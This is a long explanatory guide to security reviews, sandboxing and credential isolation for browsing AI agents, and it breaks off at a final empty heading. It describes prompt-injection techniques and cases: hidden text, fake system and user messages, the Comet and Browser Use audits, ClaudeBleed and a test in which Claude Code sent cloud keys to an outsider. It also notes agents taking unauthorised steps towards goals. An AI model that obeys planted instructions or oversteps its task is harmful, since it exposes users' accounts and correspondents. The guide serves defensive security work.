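# Safety requirements before deploying autonomous web agents: security review, sandboxing and restriction to public sites

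## Browsing agents and the ways they cause harm

A browsing agent is an AI model that operates a web browser, reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms until it finishes a task for a user. People use such agents to order groceries, book tables and sort email. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell models for this purpose to outside developers and publish safety advice for them.

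Developers of web agents often receive three pieces of advice. They should put the agent through a security review, a structured examination of what it can reach, who could misuse it and which safeguards it needs before release. They should run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach. While the agent is still a prototype, run only by its developers or a small test group, they should keep it on public websites that require no account and hold nothing sensitive. The reasons for each depend on how an agent works and how it goes wrong.

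### The agent loop

The model receives text and images and produces text, and an ordinary program that the developer controls carries out every action in the browser. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's manual for developers, describes this cycle, which it calls the "agent loop". The program sends the model the user's task and a list of available actions. The model replies with a request, such as a left click at a given point on the screen. The program carries out the click and sends back the result, often as a new screenshot. The model then either requests another action or answers in plain text, which ends the run.

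A small exercise from OpenAI illustrates the loop. A user wants to know where to collect a parcel. The web page shows that order 1042 is ready, but the locker number is hidden until someone clicks "Show pickup details". The model requests a screenshot, and the program returns one. The model locates the control in the image and requests a left click at those coordinates. The program clicks, the page displays the details, and the program sends another screenshot. The model then reads the locker number, 18, and the code, 6249, and reports them to the user.

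Most of the safety in this exercise comes from the program, whose checks and limits the model cannot get around by rewording its requests. The program rejects any click whose coordinates fall outside the control. It also blocks typing, dragging, scrolling and the page's network requests, and allows at most six exchanges with the model. At the end, it checks the page directly to confirm that the details are open.

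Agents that do useful work on real sites need much more freedom than that. They also don't always work from screenshots. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* can give the model a text list of the page's links, buttons and fields, each with a reference tag. The model then requests a click on a tag instead of a point on the screen. This often costs less to run and is more reliable when a layout shifts, but the text can include words that the page's styling hides from a human reader.

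One request can produce several actions. Claude can return a click, some typing and a keypress together, and Anthropic warns developers to place any human confirmation before each action, because a batch can finish a multistep operation in a single turn. OpenAI goes further with its GPT-6 Astra model, recommending that developers let it write short scripts that drive the browser. OpenAI notes that a single script can perform many actions, and tells developers to enforce permissions inside the environment where the script runs.

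### Logged-in sessions and the same-origin policy

The parcel page was a mock-up. A real courier might require the customer to log in first, and a login changes what the agent can do.

When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. The site treats whoever's browser presents the cookie as the account holder, so anyone who controls the browser can use the account. An agent that runs in a person's everyday browser can therefore use every account the person is still logged in to without a password, which for many people includes email, shopping and work systems. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks*, part of the documentation for a program that gives a model control of a browser, advises users to treat browser profiles as "sensitive state" and to give the agent a separate profile.

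Browsers keep sites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a page's address, so a webmail service and a shop have different origins. A script from one origin cannot read pages or data from another unless the other site permits it. Without this rule, any page a person opened could fetch their webmail in the background, with their cookies attached, and read the reply.

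The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the user, who can read a code in one tab and type it into another. An agent can do the same. Anthropic's browser tool lets the model open, list and switch between tabs, and the results from all of them go into one conversation. Anthropic notes that in Claude in Chrome, a version that works inside the user's own browser, anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of that conversation.

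Suppose the customer has webmail open beside the courier's page, and someone has planted text on the courier's page asking for the latest password-reset code. An agent that obeys will switch tabs, open the message, switch back and type the code into a box on the courier's page. The browser processes these steps as ordinary clicks and keystrokes from the account holder's machine, and no script reads anything across origins. The agent doesn't need to press a submit button, because a page's scripts can read a field while it fills up. That is presumably why OpenAI's rules count typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, along with visiting a URL that contains the data.

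Closing the webmail tab first would not fully solve the problem. If the agent has already read the message, the message text can remain in the conversation when the agent reaches the hostile page.

### Attackers, mistakes and harmful users

In January 2025 OpenAI released an early browsing agent called Operator. OpenAI's safety report on it, the *Operator System Card* (2025), sorts the dangers by whether the website, the model or the user is at fault.

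The planted text on the courier's page is a prompt injection, meaning text or images that someone places in content the agent reads so that the agent will follow someone other than its user. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the page's words in the same conversation and has to infer which has authority, which it sometimes gets wrong. Anthropic states that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in a page even when they conflict with the developer's instructions. Security researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from hostile instructions that a person types straight into the model.

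*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a real scam page that advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page's code contained a hidden message for AI systems that screen adverts. The message claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advert, and it repeated the word "APPROVED" several times. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad checker.

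An agent can also do damage without an attacker. OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, with the safeguards off, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo. The others included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The model is nearly two years old, so the error rate is out of date, but a wrong date on a reminder is no less harmful when it happens rarely. Agents can also overstep by taking unauthorised steps towards a goal. For example, an agent that cannot find a parcel might file a compensation claim in the customer's name. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* still lists "unexpected actions to solve problems" among the tool's limitations.

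Users may also ask an agent to do something harmful. In OpenAI's example, a user asked Operator to order two chemicals to a home address, and it refused because the purchase involved regulated substances. Other harmful requests include spam, fraud and impersonation.

Hostile websites and model errors overlap as sources of harm. OpenAI's report describes prompt injection as a website problem in one passage and as a kind of model mistake in another, and both descriptions are fair, because the attack needs a hostile page and a model that follows its instructions. Limiting what the agent can reach works whether an attacker tricked the agent or the agent made a mistake on its own. It does much less about a harmful user, who can send spam or harass someone from inside a secure sandbox. That risk calls for refusals, monitoring and considering beforehand who will have access.

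### Prompt injection on live websites

Unit 42 argues that attackers now use indirect injection in real attacks, and describes most earlier work as theory, demonstrations or low-impact cases such as "hire me" messages hidden in CVs. It counted 22 techniques on live sites for building and hiding injected instructions. Some shrink the text to zero size or hide it with styling rules. Others put it in the attributes of page elements or add it by script as the page loads. Attackers also split a message into pieces, encode it, or write it in several languages to get past filters. Their aims included unauthorised transactions, leaks of sensitive information, destruction of data, and pushing a phishing site up search rankings.

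Unit 42 grades these attacks by the attacker's intent, because defenders know little about which ones succeed. Its catalogue is good evidence that people are attempting them, though it offers little information on how often they succeed. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sells products against this threat and lists them in the report.

Google's researchers took a different sample and were less worried by what they found. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known injection patterns, and according to SecurityWeek they used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to discard the many false alarms. Google found that much of the suspicious text came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Sorting is also difficult because some text meant to steer agents is harmless. Unit 42's own report, for example, opens with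 a note asking AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it reproduces.

The genuine prompt injections Google found included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-ranking tricks and some malicious attacks. Some pages told agents to delete every file on the user's machine, though Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google attributing most of what it found to individual site owners running experiments or jokes. Still, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports these findings alongside work by the security firm Forcepoint. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same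 templates on several domains and took that as a sign of organised tooling.

The two accounts are compatible because Unit 42 was describing the range of attacks, while Google was describing the typical page. Google's search will also have missed some attacks, since it looked for known patterns and left social media for a separate study. A 32% rise shows that attacks increased but not how common they are, and neither source establishes how likely an agent is to meet one on a given task. Developers can, however, estimate the damage an attack would do, which both Unit 42 and Forcepoint tie to the agent's privileges. For example, an agent that only summarises a page can produce a bad summary, while one with a payment card can lose money.

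### Where the three requirements come from

Both companies train their models to resist injection, and Anthropic also uses classifiers, smaller automated checks that scan what the browser returns. Neither company relies on these defenses alone. Anthropic tells developers that its precautions "remain important even with these classifiers in place".

As of October 2026, Anthropic's manual listed four precautions. It advises developers to run the agent with minimal privileges in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or a container, which is a lighter form of isolation. It also advises them to keep sensitive data such as login details from the model, and to limit internet access to an allowlist of permitted domains. Finally, a person should confirm decisions with real consequences and anything that needs active consent, such as a payment, terms of service or even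 a cookie banner. These precautions are advisory, since developers are only told to "consider" them. The manual also explains how to supply a username and password if the model must log in, while warning that an injection can do more harm when it does. For tasks that require a logged-in session, Anthropic recommends a dedicated account with few privileges.

OpenAI began with a blunter rule. In the preview edition of OpenAI's *Computer use*, its guide for developers, it discouraged trusting the model "in fully authenticated environments or for high-stakes tasks", because the model might be open to exploits and inadvertent mistakes. That sentence has gone from the current guide. As of late November 2026 a list headed "Run safely" asks developers to do the following:

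- Restrict the environment, with an isolated browser or virtual machine, an allowlist of sites and actions, and no more access than the task needs.
- Treat screen content as untrusted, so that nothing on a page, in a document or in a tool's output can grant permission or override the user.
- Confirm consequential actions, meaning purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and others that are hard to reverse.
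- Bound and verify the run, with limits on steps, time or cost, a way to cancel, and a check of the actual outcome.

Guidance on logins has shifted from avoiding them to asking the user first. OpenAI's integration advice still calls for a human in the loop for "authenticated flows", but the same document lets an agent log in without asking again if the user's original request explicitly allowed it. These two instructions are hard to reconcile, and a cautious developer would probably follow the stricter one. The old rule is almost unchanged for experimental code. OpenAI's notes to its sample app tell developers not to point the program at authenticated, financial or medical environments.

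The sandbox requirement comes from both companies' lists. The restriction to public, non-sensitive sites combines two items, the allowlist and the advice against logins, into a stricter rule for a stage when nobody yet knows how the agent will behave. Neither list names a security review. The closest item is in the mid-2026 edition of OpenAI's *Computer use*, which advised developers to decide "up front" which sites, accounts and actions the agent may reach. OpenAI carried out a fuller review of Operator. Staff graded tasks and actions by severity and by how easily a user could undo them. The safety, security and product teams then attacked the model, the company added safeguards, and outside testers in twenty countries tried to bypass those safeguards before a limited group of users received the product.

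## What a security review examines

OpenAI had safety staff, product teams and outside testers to review Operator. A developer with a prototype usually has far less help, but the work follows a similar order. The developer lists what the agent can reach, finds the ways a stranger could steer it, judges how bad each would be, checks the ordinary code around the model, and decides who must fix what before release. Security engineers call the early steps threat modelling, which means working out how a system could go wrong before anyone attacks it.

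*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate et al., 2026) advises organisations to model threats when planning a deployment, and to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Six government agencies from five countries published the guidance on 1 May 2026, including the US agencies CISA and NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

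Suppose a developer builds a prototype agent that has no accounts, looks up one product on four public shops and writes the prices to a file. A few weeks later, someone suggests connecting the user's email so the agent can also check what the user paid last time.

### Listing what the agent can reach

Before making a list, the developer has to decide how much freedom the agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises NCSC advice that begins with this decision. An agent can suggest steps for a person to take, act with a person approving each step, or act alone. The more freely it acts, the more damage a mistake can do and the stronger the controls need to be. The price prototype could reasonably work alone, since it only reads public pages, but an agent that sends email would need stronger controls.

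The list covers accounts, cookies, files, tools and network connections. For the price prototype, it contains only four shops, an empty browser profile and one results file. But the developer should write down everything the program can reach, which is often more than the task requires. If the prototype runs on the developer's laptop, it may also be able to open personal documents or contact other machines on the office network. Someone has to notice that access before a sandbox can be set up to remove it.

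The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of more access than the job requires. One is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The other is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

A security review also examines logs and screenshots, because they record whatever the agent saw. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) describe an agent that fills in a card number on a banking site. Every engineer who can open the monitoring system can then see the number in a saved screenshot. The paper rates this kind of leak as critical, although no attacker is involved.

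Lists of an agent's permissions go out of date. In a hypothetical scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only on the first day. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. The sequence is plausible, and a review done only at launch would have missed it.

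### Tracing and rating the paths

The developer then lists every place where a stranger's words can enter the agent's conversation and every action the agent can take. Words that enter at one of those places can lead the agent to take one of those actions.

Strangers write much of what appears on a shop's website, including marketplace sellers' product descriptions, customer reviews and adverts. The price prototype reads all of it. It can open pages, click, type into search boxes and write the results file. So a seller could plant text telling AI agents that a rival's product is out of stock, and the prototype might include that claim in its comparison.

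Connecting a mailbox to the agent allows actions such as reading, sending and deleting messages. It also opens a new route for attack, because anyone who knows the user's address can send text to the agent.

Mudryi and colleagues give each threat one severity rating, which combines how likely an attack is to succeed with how much harm it would do. The table below lists these two factors separately. The ratings are illustrative, and another reviewer could reasonably rate some of them a step higher or lower.

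| Path | Four public shops, no accounts | The same prototype with email connected |
|---|---|---|
| A seller's or reviewer's text skews the comparison | Medium likelihood, low damage | Unchanged |
| The agent submits a form on a shop's site that it should have left alone | Low likelihood, low damage | Low likelihood, medium damage, since the form can carry private text |
| Planted text on a shop's page makes the agent reveal private messages | No path | Medium likelihood, high damage |
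| A stranger's email makes the agent send or forward messages | No path | Medium likelihood, high damage |
| The agent requests a password reset at a shop and reads the code from the mailbox | No path | Low likelihood, high damage |
| The agent deletes or sends the wrong message by mistake | No path | Low likelihood, medium damage |

An instruction planted in the four shops' reviews can do far more damage once the mailbox is connected, even though the reviews are no more hostile than before. It can now expose years of correspondence, when previously it could produce a bad price list.

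Limiting the agent to the four shops would not remove these new paths, because hostile text can arrive by email and private text can leave the same way. Private text could also leave through the public question box on a permitted shop's site. Making the mailbox read-only would stop the agent from sending or deleting messages, but the agent could still copy a message into a form. The user only wanted old receipts, so the best solution is probably to forward those to a separate mailbox that contains nothing else, and give the agent access only to that one.

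Nobody has good figures for how often agents encounter planted instructions, so it makes sense to address an attack path that could do a lot of damage even if it looks unlikely.

Some failures do not require an attacker. Mudryi and colleagues describe an agent that compares laptop prices but keeps favouring one brand because the model's training data contained too many positive reviews of it. The agent clicks that brand's sponsored listings and misses cheaper machines. They rate this kind of bias as medium. It matters less in a prototype whose developer checks every result, but it would matter a good deal in a product that buys the laptop.

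### The audit of Perplexity's Comet browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the security consultancy Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Comet has an assistant in a side panel that can read the current page, search the browsing history and operate the browser. Trail of Bits did the audit in April 2025 and published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026.

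The auditors first mapped the system as two zones: the user's own computer, which held cookies, browser profiles and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which held the chat and agent sessions. Then they examined the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history. Each tool carried data between the zones, so each was a possible route for taking private data out of an account where the user was logged in.

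The map told them what to attack. They built several working attacks, all with the same outcome: a user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. They used four techniques, alone or in combination:

- false instructions on how to summarise the page
- fake security checks, such as a CAPTCHA (the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs)
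- text formatted to look like instructions from the system
- text formatted to look like a message from the user

The user only had to ask for a summary of a page, one of the most ordinary uses of such an assistant, and the private data came from a site unrelated to the request.

The auditors accidentally misspelled words in one of the fake system messages, and the attack worked. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. A team that tested only the corrected version might have concluded that the agent was safe from this attack. Trail of Bits published no success rates, so the audit showed that these attacks could work but not how often.

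It recommends that developers map data flows before deployment, treat web content as less trusted than the user's words, repeatedly test the system against a growing library of injection attacks, give the agent only the permissions its job needs, and apply the usual checks to untrusted input.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credited the audit with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch". Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, soon found another gap. A month after Comet's debut, Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* quoted Brave as finding that the browser passed page text to the model "without distinguishing between the user's instructions and untrusted content". Brave planted a command in a Reddit post that could take over a user's Perplexity account if the user asked Comet to summarize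 the page. Brave had an interest in the result because it was building its own browsing agent, according to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*.

A company can block the attacks an auditor demonstrated without fixing the general weakness that lets text on a web page direct the agent's actions in a logged-in account. The review should list that weakness as unresolved until someone limits what the agent can access, even after every individual attack has stopped working.

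### Checking the ordinary software

Much of a browsing agent is ordinary code, and ordinary mistakes in it can undo the protections around the model. For an agent built as a browser extension, the reviewer reads the permissions it requests and checks which websites and other extensions can send it messages. For any agent, the reviewer reads the code that decides whether an address is allowed and lists the outside components it loads.

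Mudryi and colleagues did a white-box security review of Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, meaning that they read its source code. They chose it because its code was public and because it had the best score, 89.1%, among the agents they compared on a test of web tasks. They began with a general threat model that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to the websites and other agents around it. Then they looked for weaknesses in the code.

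The most serious flaw was in the allowlist. Browser Use let developers name the permitted sites, and a short function compared each address with that list. The function took everything before the first colon as the site's name. But a web address can include a username and password before the site's name, also separated by a colon. If the username was the name of a permitted site, the function could approve the address and let the browser go somewhere else, including to services inside a private network. The researchers scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale because the allowlist was the project's only security mechanism. The project fixed the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-47241, in version 0.1.45.

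The researchers also examined how Browser Use handled passwords. It gave the model a placeholder, such as "x_password", and substituted the real password when the model asked to type the placeholder. This kept the password from the company running the model but gave less protection against an attacker, because the researchers found nothing in the code that tied a password to the site it belonged to. In their demonstration, the agent was asked to read issue reports on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. Planted instructions in one report could make the agent send the stored login details to a site the researchers controlled. They scored this weakness 8.8.

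The demonstration would have worked even without the fault in the address check, because its configuration listed no permitted sites and the function then allowed every address. Version 0.1.45 corrected the check, but a developer who installed it and left the list empty would still have had no protection from the check. Reviewers should therefore examine both a safeguard's code and how the team has configured it.

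Mudryi and colleagues argue that closed products probably share some of these weaknesses because their designs are similar. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers examined one version of one project, and they say the open-source version is not meant for production use as it stands.

Components from other companies need the same attention. In late 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported a flaw, called ShadowPrompt, in Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* reports that the extension trusted instructions from any address ending in claude.ai, and that one of those addresses had a bug that let attackers run their own code on it. The bug was in a CAPTCHA component made by Arkose Labs. CNews' *ИИ-расширение Claude перехватывало контроль над браузером Google Chrome* (2026) reports that both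 companies fixed their part. A review of Anthropic's code alone could have found that the list of trusted addresses was too broad, but it would have missed the Arkose Labs bug that made the broad list dangerous.

Updates are a further problem because a review covers only the version the reviewer read. An extension may change several times in a month, and some agents download new packages while they run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions, checking it regularly, and having a way to return to an earlier version known to work. For a prototype, pinning the version numbers and reading the change notes before updating can be enough.

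### ClaudeBleed and authority held by design

In April 2026 the browser-security company LayerX reported another flaw in Claude in Chrome, which became known as ClaudeBleed. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) compares it to a fake remote control.

Claude's browser extension accepted instructions from scripts running on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website. It checked which site a message came from, but not who had put the script there. Because extensions can place scripts on web pages, any other extension in the same browser, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude instructions. LayerX used this flaw to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send email in the user's name and copy code from a private GitHub repository. It also had Claude summarise the last five emails, send the summary out and delete the sent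 message.

The attack needs a malicious extension that is already in the user's browser. That lowers the likelihood, though people do install extensions carelessly.

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. According to LayerX, Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and would remove the responsible code in the next release. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, added approval steps for sensitive actions but still contained that code. LayerX found that it could still take control in some modes, including one that lets Claude act without asking. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment from CyberScoop, the cybersecurity news site that published *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*.

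Two related flaws in Claude for Chrome that researchers had reported in May still worked in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, according to Techlicious' *A Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extensions read your Gmail*. Anthropic had closed both reports, saying that an internal report already covered one flaw and that nothing outside its own systems could reach the other, which independent researchers dispute. Anthropic took the extension out of beta for all paid plans in late August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

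Part of ClaudeBleed is a bug. The extension acted on messages from senders it should have refused, and Anthropic could fix that by checking who sends each message. Even with a perfect fix, Claude could still read the user's mail, share files and send messages, because people install it to do those things. A web page that fooled the model could still trigger the same actions without a rogue extension. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using legitimate authority that they lack themselves.

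A reviewer can separate a bug from the agent's authority by asking what risk would remain if the bug were perfectly fixed. The bug goes into the record with a repair and a version number. The authority remains after the bug is fixed, so the developer has to decide whether to remove it, narrow it, require a person's approval, or accept the risk and write down who accepted it.

Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a November 2026 case involving a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to an agent on one's computer. The flaw let a browser extension run code on that computer. Anthropic is retiring the feature, but Weizman argues that the risk remains because other Claude products also let the web direct an agent on the user's machine by design. Weizman's company, Forever, works on the security of extensions and AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to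 stress the point. The argument still holds, because removing one route to an agent does not reduce what the agent can do when reached by another.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated his expectation that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension is "fatally flawed". According to Particle News' *UK cyber agency*, the NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because language models do not separate instructions from data. The NCSC's conclusion is weaker than Willison's, since it recommends giving agents less authority rather than giving up on them.

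### Third parties, owners and conditions for release

The user can accept a risk to their own mailbox, but the people who wrote to them in confidence and the contacts who might receive a strange email in the user's name have not agreed to it. In the first version of the price prototype, the outsiders at risk are a seller whose price the agent gets wrong and a shop that receives junk through its forms. The second version adds the user's correspondents and contacts. Listing these people matters because a confirmation button protects the user but does little for anyone else.

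The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists merchants and host sites among the parties in an agent system, and notes that they may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. That idea is useful for large shops, but a small site or a person receiving an email is unlikely to be able to detect this.

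The developer records each finding with the path, its rating, the person responsible, and what must be true before release. For the email version of the price prototype, the entry on leaked messages might read as follows:

- **Path:** planted text on a shop's page makes the agent reveal private messages.
- **Rating:** medium likelihood, high damage, impossible to reverse.
- **Owner:** the engineer who runs the email connection.
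- **Condition for release:** the agent uses a separate mailbox containing only forwarded receipts, with no permission to send.
- **Review again if:** anyone adds a site, a tool or a new kind of message.

A named owner is important because agents make it hard to tell who is responsible. In another scenario from the joint guidance, several agents approve a payment together, and afterwards nobody can tell which step caused the mistake. The agencies want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in written policies, and to rehearse what they will do if an attacker takes over an agent.

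Some conditions apply to the whole system. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC wants an emergency shutdown, a way to "pull the plug". Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the NCSC's rule that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if its operators cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard, because no one fully understands why a language model chose a particular action. It is easier to apply if "understand" means being able to see what the agent did, and on which page.

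### What current guidance asks for

The joint guidance is the most detailed of the official documents. It has separate advice for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and the review steps appear under several of those headings. It recommends regular outside reviews of systems with high privileges. It does not rank its recommendations, so a small team has to decide which ones matter for a browser prototype.

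The agencies' guidance is stricter than the market on one point, because it advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The four-shop prototype meets that condition, but the email version does not, and neither does much of what people do with commercial browsing agents.

The NCSC's August 2026 advice is shorter and followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. The NCSC advises organisations to set the level of autonomy first and warns them not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. The advice is interim, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

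OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top ten for agentic applications. The list catalogues threats rather than setting out a review procedure, so it is most useful when the developer is looking for attack paths. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", as malicious content changing what the agent is trying to do. OWASP also proposes a principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as granting only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task needs. This goes further than limiting permissions, because two agents with access to the same mailbox can differ greatly in risk if one of them has to ask before sending each message.

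The US standards agency NIST contributes mainly through the joint guidance, which directs readers to NIST's general frameworks on AI risk, secure software development and "zero trust". Zero trust means checking every request on its merits, whatever part of the system it comes from. Claude's extension failed to do this when it trusted every script on claude.ai, although NIST did not write the principle for browsing agents.

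The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief focuses more on dividing the work between model developers and the organisations that deploy agents. It says that model developers still have work to do against prompt injection, and that deploying organisations can use established measures such as sandboxes, minimal access, monitoring and audit logs. Under this division, an application developer who buys a model from one company and runs it in a browser controlled by their own code is responsible for most of the review.

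None of these bodies claims that a review can prove an agent safe. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that many tests of agent security are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, and that such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The misspelled message in the Comet audit is a small example of this difficulty. Until the methods improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise the ability to undo and contain failures over efficiency.

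## Isolating the browser, the machine and the credentials

The review found that the price prototype had access it did not need, such as to personal documents on the developer's laptop and other machines on the office network. Isolation removes that access. The options range from a clean browser profile to a browser running on someone else's computer, and each step costs a little more.

### A fresh browser profile

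A browser profile is the folder where a browser keeps one person's cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions. A new profile has none of these, so an agent using one cannot open the developer's webmail without logging in. Brave gives its AI browsing feature a separate profile for this reason.

However, the browser is still an ordinary program on the developer's computer. It may be able to open local files, and it inherits environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to each program and often include developers' access keys. OpenAI tells developers to start the browser with an empty set of variables and to disable extensions and local file access where possible. A new profile also doesn't restrict network access, so the agent can still load an internal company wiki. The profile stops being clean as soon as someone logs in to save time, which is probably the most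 common way this layer fails.

A fresh browser profile is easy to set up. It separates accounts but leaves the computer exposed. An earlier version of Google's developer guide accepted a dedicated profile with limited permissions as a place to run an agent, alongside a container or a virtual machine. The newer version lists only the container and the virtual machine, which is better advice.

### Containers

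A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A browser inside the container cannot access a folder on the host unless the developer shares it.

OpenAI publishes instructions for building a container that runs a desktop and a browser as an ordinary user, with no route to outside sites, other containers or the host's network. It warns developers not to share personal files, credentials or the Docker socket with the container. Docker, the program that runs containers, receives commands through this socket. A program that can use the socket can usually take over the host, so one careless line in a configuration file can defeat the container's isolation.

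Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can also let a program escape. In a small prototype, a wrong setting is more likely to be the problem. The recipe also doesn't cover a browsing agent's need for internet access. For online tasks, OpenAI advises a virtual machine, or network rules that permit only the sites the task requires. Using a container takes some setup work and adds a short wait each time it starts.

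### gVisor and virtual machines

Two stronger barriers keep the program from using the host's kernel directly. gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host, and this kernel handles most of the container's requests. A virtual machine simulates a complete computer with its own kernel.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the company's experience with containers and virtual machines. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last for one session. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. Anthropic wanted a barrier that did not depend on the user's judgement, because most office workers cannot tell whether a shell command is safe to approve.

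The virtual machine caused two problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so any startup failure made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside. Corporate security software also could not monitor activity inside the machine. Administrators can now export event logs afterwards, which is less useful than live monitoring.

In another case, Anthropic writes, "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained instructions for Claude to upload other files from the folder using the attacker's access key. The network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them to work, so the files went into the attacker's account there. Anthropic now rejects requests that lack the virtual machine's own session token.

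Anthropic found that gVisor and the standard virtual machine software were dependable, but the filter it had written itself failed. A small team should therefore use established tools and write as little of its own isolation code as it can. For the price prototype, a container with strict network rules is probably enough. A virtual machine is worth the longer startup if the model writes its own scripts to drive the browser, because nobody will have read that code before it runs.

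### Browsers hosted remotely

A developer can also rent a browser that runs on a cloud company's machines and control it over the network. Google sells one that runs in a container and accepts either simple commands or a standard debugging connection. The agent then has no path to the developer's files or office network, and a page that exploits a flaw in the browser attacks a rented container instead of the developer's laptop.

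When a cloud company hosts the browser, it handles the pages, the screenshots and any cookies, and has to keep its customers apart. The commands that control the browser also need protecting, because they travel over a network. OpenAI's sample desktop, for example, can be viewed without a password, which is tolerable only because access is limited to a single trusted machine. OpenAI tells developers to authenticate every session before they deploy such a service. The other drawbacks are the rental fee, a delay on each action, and the need to get logins safely onto a computer the user does not own.

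### Keeping secrets outside

None of these layers protects a password that the developer puts inside the environment. Keeping the password out prevents a hostile page, a mistake by the model or a careless user from exposing it there.

In February 2026, as a test, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read a file of cloud access keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Training the model to distrust web pages doesn't prevent this, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by putting the file out of reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

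A browsing agent sometimes has to log in, and a password manager can do that part for it. 1Password offers a version for Claude that works as follows:

1. Claude asks for a login for a particular site.
2. The 1Password app on the user's computer shows the request, and the user approves it, chooses another login or refuses.
3. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password's browser extension fills in the details and submits the form.
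4. Claude learns whether the login succeeded. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.

Claude sees the entry's title, username and website, but not the password. The extension fills a login only on a site that matches the saved address. Researchers who examined Browser Use found that it lacked this check. The extension discards the approved logins when the session ends or after nine hours, whichever comes first. 1Password has a similar arrangement for remote browsers that sends the login over an encrypted channel.

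The Claude version currently needs a Mac and does not support passkeys, according to 1Password's setup guide, and sites that use "sign in with Google" may not work. A bigger limitation is that 1Password does not control what the agent does after signing in, which the company lists as an accepted risk. An attacker who cannot steal the password can still misuse the account while the agent has it open.

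### Destroying the environment after each run

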